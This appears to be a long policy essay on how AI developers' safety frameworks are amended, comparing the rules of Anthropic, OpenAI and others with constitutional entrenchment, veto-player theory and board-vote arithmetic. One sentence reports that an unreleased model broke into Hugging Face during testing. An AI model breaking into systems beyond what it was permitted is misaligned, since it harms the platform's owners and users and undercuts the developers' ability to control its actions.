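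Changes to the framework go through the same process. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone they designate decides. That person can also act without the group, so the group cannot block a change by delaying its advice. The board can reverse the decision.

The main difference from Anthropic is that an OpenAI amendment stands if the board does nothing, whereas an Anthropic amendment fails without the board's approval. A busy committee is less likely to reopen a settled question than to ask for more time before voting on it, even if its formal power is just as great in both cases.

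The advisory group has a firmer role in setting the threat models, which describe how a model could cause severe harm and set the thresholds at which safeguards apply. The group "reviews and approves" them, so its consent is required, although the people giving it are still company leaders.

OpenAI can also end the halt required by the framework's strictest red line without amending the framework. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. On this wording, the company can lift the halt by completing a document. That is reasonable if the standard is demanding, so a drafter should make approving such a standard as hard as amending the framework.

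On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company had concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

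A company invites suspicion when it rewrites its rules just as a model approaches the strictest of them. In this case, though, OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training, put its largest run on hold and required new monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to computing needs. It also kept applying its existing framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, designated Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

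The August announcement gave the public some warning of a change, though the amendment rule did not require any. Such warning is less useful than formal notice, because people can't assess a revision until they see its text.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a second document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers requirements in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews the framework at least every twelve months, and the people who can propose updates include its top lawyer and the executives in charge of safety systems and information security.

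The two documents cover somewhat different dangers. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The risks in the Frontier Governance Framework include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Changing one document therefore doesn't necessarily change the other, and a drafter should state which one contains the red line.

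### The other developers

Microsoft's framework, as published in 2025, requires its Chief Responsible AI Officer to review updates before the company adopts them. The company publishes updates when it adopts them, if it considers publication appropriate.

G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates that signed the Seoul commitments, has a fuller amendment rule than several much larger companies. Under its 2025 framework, an internal governance board proposes changes and an executive committee approves them. G42 also provides for a yearly outside review of whether the framework is adequate. This is the closest any of these developers comes to outside review of amendments, but the reviewer assesses the existing framework rather than proposed changes.

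Amazon's 2025 framework includes a review at least once a year but names no one who must approve the result. The 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI named no approver either. Google DeepMind has also stopped naming its internal councils, which makes it even harder to guess who decides there. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since issued newer versions, so their rows in the table describe the 2025 frameworks, except for the last column, which also includes later practice.

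| Developer and text | Who proposes | Who approves | Who is consulted | Notice before effect | Outside review of the change | Vote threshold | Expiry or review date | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None; publication by the effective date | None | None | None | Changelog and most marked-up versions |
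| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Open; Safety Advisory Group may recommend changes | Leadership; board can reverse | Safety Advisory Group | None | None | None | Yearly review | Changelog |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | None | None | None | Periodic review, no date | Announcements |
| Meta, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | None | None | None | No fixed date | Changelog |
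| xAI, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | None | None | None | No fixed date | No account of changes |
| Microsoft, 2025, with 2026 interval | Not named | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Not named | None | None | None | Discussion every twelve months | Summary of changes |
| Amazon, 2025 | Not named | Not named | Not named | None | None | None | Yearly review | None required |
| G42, 2025 | Internal governance board | Executive committee | Not named | None | None; yearly outside review of the whole framework | None | Yearly review | None required |

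None of these rules requires a supermajority, a fixed notice period or the consent of anyone outside the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the closest to an outside body with a formal role, only advises on amendments. None of the frameworks expires if the company fails to renew it, and if a yearly review produces no change, the old text stays in force.

Companies may have stricter rules that they don't publish. A board's bylaws or a committee's terms of reference could, for example, require a larger majority for certain decisions. But outsiders can't rely on an unpublished rule or notice when the company drops it. California's law requires developers to publish and justify material changes to the frameworks it covers, but it doesn't give outsiders a say in those changes.

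### Why developers keep their policies easy to change

Developers openly say they want room to revise their policies. "We have always intended for our RSP to be a living document," Anthropic writes, and it expects to keep updating the policy as it learns about risks and safeguards. After the review that found its lapses under the first version, Anthropic concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". OpenAI similarly writes in its legal framework that "we expect our approach will continue to evolve".

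The most specific defence concerns testing. In October 2024 Anthropic decided not to have its board approve evaluations in advance, explaining that "our most accurate tests change frequently". This is persuasive, because a director can add little to the choice of a test that researchers may replace within months, and a slow approval process could leave the company using a test it knows to be poor.

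The argument is much weaker for a promise to withhold a model until safeguards are ready. New evidence can show that such a promise was a mistake, but a company would rarely need to drop it immediately. Easy amendment may encourage a developer to promise more, since it can correct errors later, but it also makes the promise less valuable to everyone relying on it.

Anthropic's clause requires board approval for large and small changes alike. Version 3.4 of its policy changed the threshold for automated AI research, reduced the number of employees who must see fully unredacted Risk Reports and corrected some typos. Typo corrections don't need board approval, but it may be too weak a requirement for changing a threshold that determines when the company's strongest remaining commitments apply.

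## Choosing which commitments to protect, and how strongly

If a single board vote gives too little protection, a drafter can either make every commitment harder to change or sort the commitments into tiers and make some harder to change than others. Constitution drafters have long faced the same choice, and many have chosen tiers.

### One procedure or several tiers

The US Constitution has the same demanding amendment procedure for nearly all of its text. An amendment normally needs approval from two-thirds of each house of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. In *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, the legal scholar Richard Albert describes reform proposals of every kind as "dead on arrival", whether or not they are worth adopting.

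In *Tiered Constitutional Design*, the law professors Dixon and Landau (2018) argue that a moderate amendment rule may be too strict for routine updates and still too lax to stop a government from dismantling the checks on its own power. They prefer a tiered design, in which most provisions are fairly easy to change and a few are much harder.

In South Africa, an ordinary amendment needs two-thirds of the National Assembly. Changing the Bill of Rights also needs the support of six of the nine provinces. Changing the founding values, such as human dignity and multi-party democracy, needs 75 percent of the Assembly and six provinces. Canada has five procedures. The default requires the approval of both houses of Parliament and two-thirds of the provinces, which together must contain at least half the population. Every province must agree to a change in the monarchy, the composition of the Supreme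 Court or three other subjects. Parliament can change many rules about its own houses by passing a law.

A higher tier helps only if it obstructs the people most likely to misuse the lower one. California's voters can amend the state constitution by popular initiative, but a "revision" must first pass the legislature by two-thirds. The state's supreme court treats a change as a revision mainly when it alters the structure of government, so in 2009 it upheld an initiative that had ended same-sex marriage. Dixon and Landau suspect that this is backwards, because initiatives are most useful against politicians who are protecting their own positions and most dangerous to unpopular minorities. In an AI company the main worry is management under commercial pressure, so a top tier that only required more management signatures would add little.

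Dixon and Landau recommend few tiers, perhaps two, not counting the rules for replacing the whole constitution. Three seems right for a safety framework, because the framework contains operational detail that a country would leave to ordinary legislation. Staff could change the bottom tier and would record their changes, the board would have to approve changes to the middle tier, and changes to the top tier would require more than an ordinary board vote.

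### Unamendable clauses

Some constitutions make their most important provisions impossible to amend. Germany's Basic Law has what lawyers call an eternity clause, which bars any amendment that affects the country's federal structure or certain basic principles, including human dignity. Such a clause sends the strongest possible signal about what a country stands for, and Dixon and Landau think this is probably why Germany adopted one after the Second World War.

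Honduras shows the danger of an unamendable rule. Its 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term, barred any amendment of that limit, and removed from office any official who tried to change it. When President Manuel Zelaya proposed a non-binding poll on replacing the constitution, his opponents said he wanted to stay in power, though he never said so. The crisis ended in a military coup. In 2015 the Supreme Court removed the term limit anyway. Dixon and Landau think the unamendable clause may have added to the frustration on both sides, because it left them no agreed way to settle the dispute.

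Entrenchment also protects bad bargains as effectively as good principles. Until 1808, the US Constitution barred amendments to certain provisions that protected the slave trade. As a compromise, Albert has suggested making a provision unamendable for a fixed period and very hard to amend after that.

A company has even less reason than a country to declare a red line permanent, because its board can replace the whole policy, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. If a board must either obey the red line or abandon the policy, it may discard far more than it needs to when it has good grounds for a small correction. A very demanding amendment procedure gives most of the protection of a permanent red line and still lets the board make such a correction openly.

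### Binding a later self, or someone else

Advocates of entrenchment usually draw on the comparison with Ulysses that Elster popularised in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster also traced it to Spinoza, who noted that the Persians worshipped their kings as gods but did not let them repeal established laws.

Holmes adds that constraints can also help people act. A group cannot decide anything together until it has settled how to decide, and it will get little done if it reopens that question at every meeting. A constitution that fixes the procedure therefore helps later majorities govern. Dixon argues in a 2022 essay on the legal blog Balkinization that when amendment is too easy, people are less willing to negotiate compromises because they expect the other side to undo them.

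Thomas Jefferson doubted that anyone had the right to bind the next generation. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have "neither powers nor rights over it". He concluded that every constitution expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right". According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the living owe a debt for the improvements the dead have left them, including the constitution.

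The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticises the comparison with Ulysses. Ulysses knows that the song will cause his later wish to steer towards the rocks. But citizens who oppose an entrenched rule may have thought about it as carefully as the people who wrote it. If so, entrenchment gives one side of a reasonable disagreement a lasting victory. Waldron also distinguishes fixing a procedure from ruling out particular results, so he doesn't accept that Holmes's argument justifies both.

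The historian Jens Arup Seip did much to make Elster doubt his earlier view. Seip had objected that "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than what he had first argued.

Jefferson's objection has little force against a company, because a new director can read the rules and decline the seat. A red line that matters over the next three years will also often bind the same people who adopted it, and Jefferson accepted in an 1824 letter that a generation may bind itself while most of its members are alive. Madison's reply applies well to companies, because later directors inherit the staff and goodwill that a promise attracted. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Someone who took a job partly because of a red line has a fair complaint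 if the board drops it casually.

Binding others is less troubling in a company than in a democracy, because directors are supposed to bind managers. A red line also mainly protects outsiders, who have no vote in the company, so a board majority lacks the authority that makes Jefferson and Waldron reluctant to restrain a democratic majority. Seip's remark is still a useful warning, though, because founders could label their own control of the company a safety commitment and entrench it.

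Holmes's argument supports a settled amendment procedure more clearly than it supports any particular red line. Waldron's objection is the one drafters should take most seriously, because people at the same developer can disagree in good faith about whether pausing unilaterally makes the world safer, and entrenching one answer does not make it correct. This is a good reason to reserve the top tier for commitments whose purpose is not seriously disputed.

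### Tests for the top tier

A harder procedure will stop some harmful changes and also some sensible ones. Let q be the probability that a proposal to loosen a commitment is harmful, H the loss if a harmful proposal passes, and D the loss if a sensible one fails. If the procedure stops a fraction s of the harmful proposals and a fraction t of the sensible ones, it is worth having when

q × s × H > (1 − q) × t × D.

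Nobody can estimate these numbers well for an AI developer, but the inequality suggests three things to check before putting a commitment in the top tier.

One consideration is whether the drafter can state the commitment without relying on a measurement that researchers are likely to replace. In *Constitutional amendment rules*, Dixon describes the usual purpose of amendment as correcting earlier choices in light of new information. A commitment tied to a particular test score will often need such corrections, so a larger share of the proposals to change it will be sensible and q will be low.

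The drafter should also ask whether people will still support the commitment's purpose in a few years, whichever company is ahead. A promise that makes sense only while rivals behave in a certain way fails this test unless its wording covers what happens if they stop.

Finally, a breach of the commitment should be hard to reverse, which makes H large compared with D. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company can recover from an expensive delay like that, but it can't undo the theft of its model weights or the release of a pathogen.

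Few commitments will, or should, pass all three tests. Dixon and Landau warn that a constitution with too much in its top tier becomes rigid. Ecuador's constitution, for example, has one of the world's longest lists of rights and requires a constituent assembly to restrict any of them.

The drafter must then decide how to describe what the top tier protects. A list of clauses is clear, but people can work around it. A government that wants to silence critics can leave the free-speech clause alone and take over the media regulator and the courts. Hungary's ruling party defended each of its constitutional changes by pointing to a similar law in another democracy, but together the changes made the party very hard to remove. A broad standard such as "fundamental structure" covers these indirect routes, but it depends on a trustworthy interpreter, and the public can more easily rally around a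 plain rule. Dixon and Landau therefore suggest using both in many cases. A safety framework could list its protected commitments and add that any change, or combination of changes, counts as amending one of them if it would let the company release a model that the existing text would block.

### Three provisions from Anthropic's policy

| Provision | Depends on a measurement likely to change? | Stable purpose? | Breach hard to reverse? | Tier |
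|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to delay a model until its risks are contained | No | Yes, if the wording deals with rivals | Yes | Top |
| Capability threshold for novel biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Yes | Middle |
| Interval between rounds of testing | Yes | Yes, but the exact number is a matter of convenience | No | Bottom |

**The pause commitment.** Anthropic's original promise had a stable aim, preventing a catastrophe, but the company came to doubt that pausing unilaterally would always serve it. If the board had put the unconditional promise in the top tier and the doubt proved right, the company would have been stuck with a harmful rule, and its staff would have had a strong reason to reinterpret what counted as adequate safeguards. The narrower promise in the current policy is a better candidate for that tier. It applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead, and allows work to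 continue only if there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Under the present rule, the board could drop even this narrower promise on the day a finished model failed to meet it. The top tier would prevent that, but only if the drafter first fixed the wording. As written, the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a voting rule cannot stop the company from changing that belief.

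**The biological-weapons threshold.** Anthropic sets its threshold for novel weapons at models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development. Its notes refer to a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. Some of these details will become outdated, though the purpose should last. Anthropic already revised the threshold in May 2026 so that it more closely matched the danger the company had in mind.

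In the top tier, a threshold could stay in force for months after the company's own experts had stopped believing in it. In the bottom tier, staff could raise it the week before a release, and the promise to delay would remain in the policy without applying to the new model. The middle tier avoids both problems reasonably well. A drafter could also add to the top tier a companion promise that does not depend on the details. In its policy, Anthropic makes such a promise for known weapons, saying that the specifics of its protections may change but that it will keep them at least as robust.

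The drafter needs to check how the tiers refer to each other. Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by its research-automation threshold. When the company reworded that threshold in July 2026, it also changed which models the promises would cover. Under the effects-based wording above, such a change would belong in the top tier if it let the company proceed with a model that the old definition would have delayed. Otherwise, it would stay in the middle tier.

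A test that is a few days late does little lasting harm if the company runs it before releasing the model. If the testing interval were in the top tier, a company running late would have to rush its tests, use its hardest amendment procedure to move a date, or break one of its most important commitments. Directors who had to use that procedure every few months would come to treat it as routine. Putting the interval in the bottom tier has a risk too, since staff could keep extending it until the tests meant little. The top tier should therefore contain a promise to test every substantially more capable model before release, and the people who run the tests should set the interval.

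### Protecting the amendment rule itself

An amendment rule has to be at least as hard to change as any commitment it protects, because the lower of the two thresholds determines how well the commitment is protected. Suppose a ten-member board needs eight votes to loosen a red line but only six to change the amendment rule. Six directors who want to drop the red line can first vote to lower the requirement from eight votes to six, and then drop it.

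Canada requires every province to agree to a change in its amendment procedures. South Africa puts its amendment rule in the same tier as its founding values, and Nigeria requires four-fifths of both houses, instead of the usual two-thirds, to change its amendment rule. The US Constitution, by contrast, does not expressly protect its rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Some scholars therefore think an ordinary amendment could delete that rule first, after which a state could lose its equal vote without consenting. Anthropic's amendment clause has no extra protection either.

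The list of what belongs in each tier needs the same protection, and so does the power to decide which tier a proposed change falls into. Ecuador's rule for sorting amendments made presidential term limits easier to remove than to restore. In 2014 its Constitutional Court let the legislature abolish the limits by the easiest procedure, partly because the court thought the change expanded the rights of voters and candidates. Three years later a new president wanted to restore them, but faced a credible threat that the court would require a constituent assembly because restoring the limits would restrict those rights.

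Ecuador at least gave the decision to a court. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer both helps propose amendments and interprets the policy, so under a tiered version the same person could propose a change and classify it as minor. The amendment rule should send doubtful cases to someone who did not propose the change, and put the change in the higher tier if doubt remains. It should also cover replacing the whole policy.

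## Who must approve a change, and by what majority

Changing a top-tier commitment should require more than an ordinary board vote. A drafter can require the consent of another person or body, the agreement of a larger share of the directors, or both. Even requirements that look strict can add almost nothing if the people who must agree all think alike or all depend on the same executive.

### What another veto holder adds

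The political scientist George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) that change in a government generally becomes harder as more people or bodies hold a veto and as their preferences move further apart. But a new veto holder is "absorbed", and makes no difference, if their preferences lie between those of the existing ones.

Suppose the security around a model's weights can range from 0 (none) to 10 (the strictest available), and a company has committed to level 8. The chief executive prefers 3 and the board prefers 5. Each will accept any level at least as close to their ideal as 8 is. The chief executive therefore accepts anything from 0 to 8 and the board anything from 2 to 8, so they can agree on any level from 2 to 8.

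Giving a veto to a safety officer who prefers level 4 doesn't change the range of levels that can pass, because the officer accepts everything the board accepts, though the company can then say that three parties must approve. A trustee who prefers level 7 is more useful, because she accepts only levels between 6 and 8. A trustee who prefers level 9 would block every loosening.

A veto's value can change when someone new takes office. In France, the president's power to refuse to sign government decrees matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, but the majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. Similarly, a trustee's veto over amendments is worth little if management can get the same result by reissuing the policy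 under another name.

The person who writes the proposal also has an advantage. When the approver is the trustee who prefers level 7, the chief executive can propose a level just above 6, and the trustee will accept it because she likes it slightly better than 8. If she wrote the proposal, she would offer 7, and the chief executive and the board would both accept. Approvers who can only say yes or no therefore tend to get the least they will accept. They should be able to amend a proposal and vote on each change separately, so that management cannot attach an unpopular loosening to several sensible corrections.

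### The arithmetic for a board of seven

Consider a proposal that would loosen a red line in a harmful way. The commercial case for it is strong and the harm is uncertain, so each of seven directors, deciding independently, backs it with probability 0.6. If p is that probability and k is the number of votes needed, the chance that the proposal passes is

P = Σ C(7, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 7,

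where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j directors out of seven. For a sound change, suppose that p is 0.9. The table gives the results, along with two cases in which the directors don't decide independently.

| Votes needed | Sound change, independent directors | Harmful change, independent directors | Harmful change, four directors vote as a bloc | Harmful change, all follow the chief executive |
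|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 71% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 42% | 56% | 60% |
| 6 | 85% | 16% | 39% | 60% |
| 7 | 48% | 3% | 13% | 60% |

If the directors vote independently of each other, requiring a fifth vote cuts the harmful change's chance of passing by 29 percentage points and the sound change's by only 2. Requiring a sixth vote cuts them by a further 26 and 12 points, respectively. Requiring unanimity cuts the harmful change's chance by another 13 points but the sound change's by another 37, so the sound change fails more often than it passes.

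If harmful and sound proposals to a seven-member board are equally common, requiring a sixth vote is worthwhile whenever a harmful change would do at least half as much damage as losing a sound one. Requiring a seventh is worthwhile only if a harmful change would do almost three times as much damage. Five or six votes is probably a better choice than unanimity, even though a catastrophe could easily do that much damage. Under unanimity, one director can hold out for an unrelated concession, and a company that cannot fix a faulty rule will be tempted to reinterpret it.

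These figures also assume that the board votes once. If management brings the harmful proposal back every quarter and the directors consider it afresh each time, it passes under a six-vote rule within a year about half the time. A drafter can deal with this by barring a rejected proposal from returning for a year unless there is new evidence.

### Directors who vote together

The last column of the table shows what happens when every director follows the chief executive. The chief executive then makes the decision alone, however demanding the rule looks. The harmful change, which the chief executive backs with probability 0.6, passes 60 percent of the time whether the rule requires four votes or seven. A sound change passes 90 percent of the time, again at any threshold.

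Real boards probably fall somewhere in between. If the chief executive and three loyal colleagues vote as a bloc and the other three directors decide independently, the harmful change passes under a six-vote rule 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent when all seven directors decide independently.

Tsebelis's theory leads to the same conclusion. If the seven directors are ranked from strictest to most lenient, a four-vote rule gives the decisive vote to the fourth strictest, a five-vote rule to the third strictest and a six-vote rule to the second strictest. Raising the threshold therefore helps only if the stricter directors differ from the one in the middle.

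An independent veto can do more than a higher threshold. Suppose the board follows the chief executive, but a body of trustees must also consent. The trustees decide separately, backing the harmful change with probability 0.3 and the sound one with probability 0.9. The harmful change now passes 18 percent of the time and the sound one 81 percent, which is almost as good as a six-vote rule on a board of seven independent directors. The hard part is finding trustees this sceptical and well informed, and making sure they stay that way.

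### Who chooses the approvers, and what they are told

An approver's independence depends largely on who can appoint and remove them. Tsebelis notes that in parliamentary systems the majority in parliament chooses the government, so requiring both to agree adds little. A safety committee that the chief executive appoints has the same weakness. A drafter should therefore check who selects each approving body and what those people want.

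The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to appoint them. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 437* lets the holders of a majority of shares remove directors with or without cause, subject to exceptions. If loosening a red line takes five votes on a seven-member board and four directors are in favour, whoever can replace one of the other three can supply the fifth vote. A six-vote rule would require two replacements. The amendment rule could prevent this by barring directors who joined after management made the proposal from voting on it, while still counting their seats in the total.

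The same act allows a charter to give some directors more voting power than others, so a drafter needs to count votes as well as directors. The board's size can also change. Five votes are a large majority on a board of seven but a minority on a board of eleven, so the rule should specify a fraction of all seats instead of a fixed number. Even a fraction offers limited protection if management's allies can create new seats and fill them, so the board's size needs some protection too.

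Even directors with no particular loyalties can make the same mistake, because they usually learn about test results, costs and competitors from management. Suppose a one-sided briefing makes the harmful change look as good as a sound one, so that each director backs it with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. Under a six-vote rule, the change then passes 85 percent of the time instead of 16 percent. If three of the seven directors get their own advice and remain at 0.6, it passes 49 percent of the time.

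Approvers should therefore receive the underlying evidence as well as management's summary, and hear directly from the people who ran the tests. They need staff or advisers who don't report to the proposers. The rule could also require someone who opposes the change to write the case against it, since an executive who wants a proposal to pass is unlikely to present the objections well.

### Absent directors, vacant seats and casting votes

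The number of votes needed for "two-thirds of the board" depends on whether the rule counts all the seats, the directors in office, those at the meeting, or those who vote. Under the Delaware Code, a majority of all directors is normally enough to hold a meeting, and a majority of those present can decide. On a board of seven, four directors can meet and three can approve an ordinary decision. The bylaws can usually lower the attendance requirement to one-third. Three directors could then meet, and two of them would satisfy a two-thirds rule that counted only those present.

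Shareholder votes raise the same problem. In *Salama v. Simon*, the Delaware Court of Chancery distinguished between a majority of all outstanding shares, a majority of the shares represented at the meeting, and a majority of the votes cast. If approval requires a majority of all outstanding shares, abstaining has the same effect as voting against, so opponents "can simply do nothing".

Setting the threshold as a share of all seats is the safest choice for a red line, but it makes the rule stricter whenever someone is absent. By Tsebelis's formula, if a proposal needs half of all members and a share a of them are absent, it needs more than (1/2)/(1 − a) of those who vote. When a quarter are absent, a simple majority becomes two-thirds, and when half are absent, it becomes unanimity.

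On the board of seven, a five-vote rule becomes five out of six when one seat is vacant. The harmful change then passes 23 percent of the time instead of 42, and the sound one 89 percent instead of 97. That is tolerable for a few months. With two vacancies the rule requires unanimity, and with three nobody can correct the red line. Setting a deadline for filling seats is better than lowering the number of votes required while they are vacant, because a lower requirement would give management a reason to leave them vacant.

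A casting vote, by contrast, makes a change easier to pass. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of Anthropic's seven board seats was vacant and its chief executive could normally break ties. On such a board, the chief executive and two allies can pass an ordinary resolution against three opponents. Under the same probabilities as before, a harmful change that needs a simple majority passes 68 percent of the time with the casting vote and 54 percent without it. Requiring five votes removes this advantage if the rule also bars anyone's vote from counting twice.

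### Changing the amendment rule first

The previous section's example, in which directors lower the required vote and then drop the red line, assumes that an amendment rule can be used to amend itself. Some legal theorists have questioned this, including the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who thought it was a paradox. Suppose a clause makes a change valid if, and only if, five directors approve it, and five directors vote to replace "five" with "four". The new clause is valid only because of the old one, yet the two contradict each other about what makes a change valid. Ross concluded that a supreme amendment rule cannot lawfully authorise its own amendment.

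The philosopher Peter Suber sets out this puzzle in *Self-Application*, part of a book-length reply to Ross. He accepts that the contradiction is hard to remove, but argues that the law can function despite it. He reports in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* that 47 American states have used their amendment clauses to amend those same clauses without a challenge on this ground. A drafter therefore can't rely on logic to stop a board from lowering its own threshold.

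New Mexico's constitution contains a common drafting mistake. Under one section, only a constitutional convention may change the ordinary amendment procedure, but that section does not restrict changes to itself. In 1970 the state's attorney general concluded that an ordinary amendment could repeal it. Several attempts to repeal it failed, but an ordinary amendment about legislative sessions may already have changed the protected procedure indirectly. According to one attorney general, that amendment stopped the legislature from considering constitutional amendments in even-numbered years.

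Economists have studied which voting rules survive when people can vote to change them. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) describe a constitution in which ordinary decisions need s votes and changing s needs S votes. The constitution is "self-stable" if fewer than S people prefer any single alternative to s. California's rules for school bonds failed this test. Bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 percent of voters approved a measure that lowered it to 55 percent.

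For an AI developer, s is the number of directors' votes needed to loosen a red line, and S is the number needed to change s. If both are five, nobody can use a rule change as a shortcut during a dispute, because five directors can already loosen the red line directly and four cannot lower the threshold.

The risk then is that a board with several directors who expect to favour change will lower the threshold when no model is close to a red line and nobody is paying attention. In Barbera and Jackson's model, people choose between voting rules before they know how they will vote on a particular proposal. Those who expect to favour change often want a low threshold, and those who expect to oppose it want a high one. Requiring six votes to change a five-vote rule gives some protection, but Barbera and Jackson show that even a constitution with simple majorities for ordinary decisions and two-thirds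 for amendments can be unstable, depending on the voters.

If a Delaware corporation's charter requires a larger vote than the law does, only that larger vote can alter or repeal the requirement, according to the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*. This doesn't cover ordinary company policies, so a safety framework needs its own version of this rule. It could read: "No one may amend, suspend, replace or repeal this section, including this sentence, except by the vote that this section requires."

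Even a clause that protects itself from amendment can be bypassed by a route it does not cover. The charter of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required two-thirds of the shareholders' votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation, with a new charter that was inconsistent with some of those articles. Fioravanti (2024), in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc*, ruled that a simple majority was enough because the two-thirds requirement did not apply to conversions. The chief executive controlled about 49 percent of the votes, so he needed few others to reach a majority. A drafter who wants the higher vote to cover mergers, conversions and transfers of models should name them in the clause.

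### What supermajority rules have protected in other companies

The Trade Desk's clause did little to restrain its chief executive, but it protected him because the other shareholders, with about 51 percent of the votes, could not reach two-thirds without him. A supermajority rule always gives a veto to whoever controls enough votes to block a change, and in ordinary companies that is often management.

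*What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) examined how such protections relate to the value of American companies, using an index of six provisions that help managers keep their jobs. Three were supermajority rules or similar limits on changing the charter, changing the bylaws and approving mergers. The others were staggered boards (on which only some directors face election each year), poison pills (which make hostile takeovers prohibitively expensive) and golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs after a takeover).

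Their data came from surveys of 1,400 to 1,800 companies each, published between 1990 and 2002. They measured a company's value by the ratio of its assets' market value to their book value. Companies with more of the six provisions were worth less, and each provision was associated with lower value even after controlling for the others. Shareholders also disliked supermajority rules, and passed every non-binding resolution against them that came to a vote in 2003 and 2004.

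This doesn't prove that supermajority rules harm companies. Managers of struggling companies have more reason to protect themselves, so low value may lead companies to adopt the rules. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of cause open, though they found that companies with more of these protections in 1990 had lower values years later, even after accounting for their value in 1990. Their evidence on charter amendments is also limited, because only about 3 percent of the companies required a supermajority to amend the charter.

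Cremers, Masconale and Sepe challenged the finding in *Commitment and Entrenchment in Corporate Governance*, using data on 2,186 companies from 1978 to 2008. They also found that companies with more protection tended to have lower value than other companies. But when they followed each company over time, the results depended on who had agreed to the protection. Value tended to rise with staggered boards and with supermajority rules for charters and mergers, all of which generally need shareholders' approval. It tended to fall with poison pills, golden parachutes and supermajority rules for bylaws, which they classify as protections boards can adopt alone.

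Cremers and colleagues argue that shareholders who accept such limits are making a commitment, which lets directors pursue projects that take years to pay off and lets employees and customers rely on the company's plans. The case for entrenching a red line is similar, but the evidence is weak for charter supermajorities and stronger for staggered boards. Charter supermajorities were associated with higher company value, but the association was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the correlation between observations of the same company in different years.

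Both studies measure value to shareholders, but a red line may be worth keeping because it protects other people at shareholders' expense. So neither study can show whether a supermajority rule would preserve a safety commitment. They are more useful as a warning about who benefits from such a rule. On a board of seven, a five-vote rule lets any three directors block a change, and a six-vote rule lets any two block it. If the blocking directors are founders or executives, and the rule also covers removing executives or altering founders' voting rights, it will entrench them along with the red line. The higher vote should therefore apply only to the listed safety commitments and to the supermajority rule itself.

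## Notice periods, publication of changes and outside review

Even under a six-vote rule, six directors who agree can weaken a red line one day and release a model under the new wording the next. A notice period would delay the change, giving people outside the board time to object while the old commitment is still in force.

### What a delay buys and what it costs

Employees are probably the most useful readers of a proposed change, because they know the models and the company depends on their work. Anthropic promises in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and it lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously. But a proposed change isn't a breach, so employees who dislike one need to hear about it in time to object. Regulators and outside researchers need time too, especially if they could check a claim about rivals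 that the company's argument depends on.

A notice period also reduces the pressure to loosen a rule just before a launch. With 60 days' notice, the narrower security standard that Anthropic adopted eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 would have taken effect on July 13, 2025. Until then, Anthropic would have had to protect the model's weights against a wider group of insiders or delay the release by seven weeks. Outsiders would have had two months to dispute the company's view that the stricter wording added little protection, though if that view was right, the wait would have been mostly wasted.

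A company can avoid most of the delay from a notice period by announcing the change two months before the model is ready. Notice would still help, because the public would see the proposal before the company had arranged a launch around it. A stricter rule would hold every model to the wording in force when its training began. This would remove the temptation to amend a commitment for the sake of one model, but the company might have to follow wording it knows is mistaken for a whole generation of models.

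The main drawback of a notice period is that a faulty rule stays in force for longer. Publishing a draft can also reveal a security weakness or the abilities of an unreleased model. These problems are serious for test procedures and much smaller for a promise to withhold a model, so notice periods belong mainly in the upper tiers.

### Rulemaking and successive parliaments

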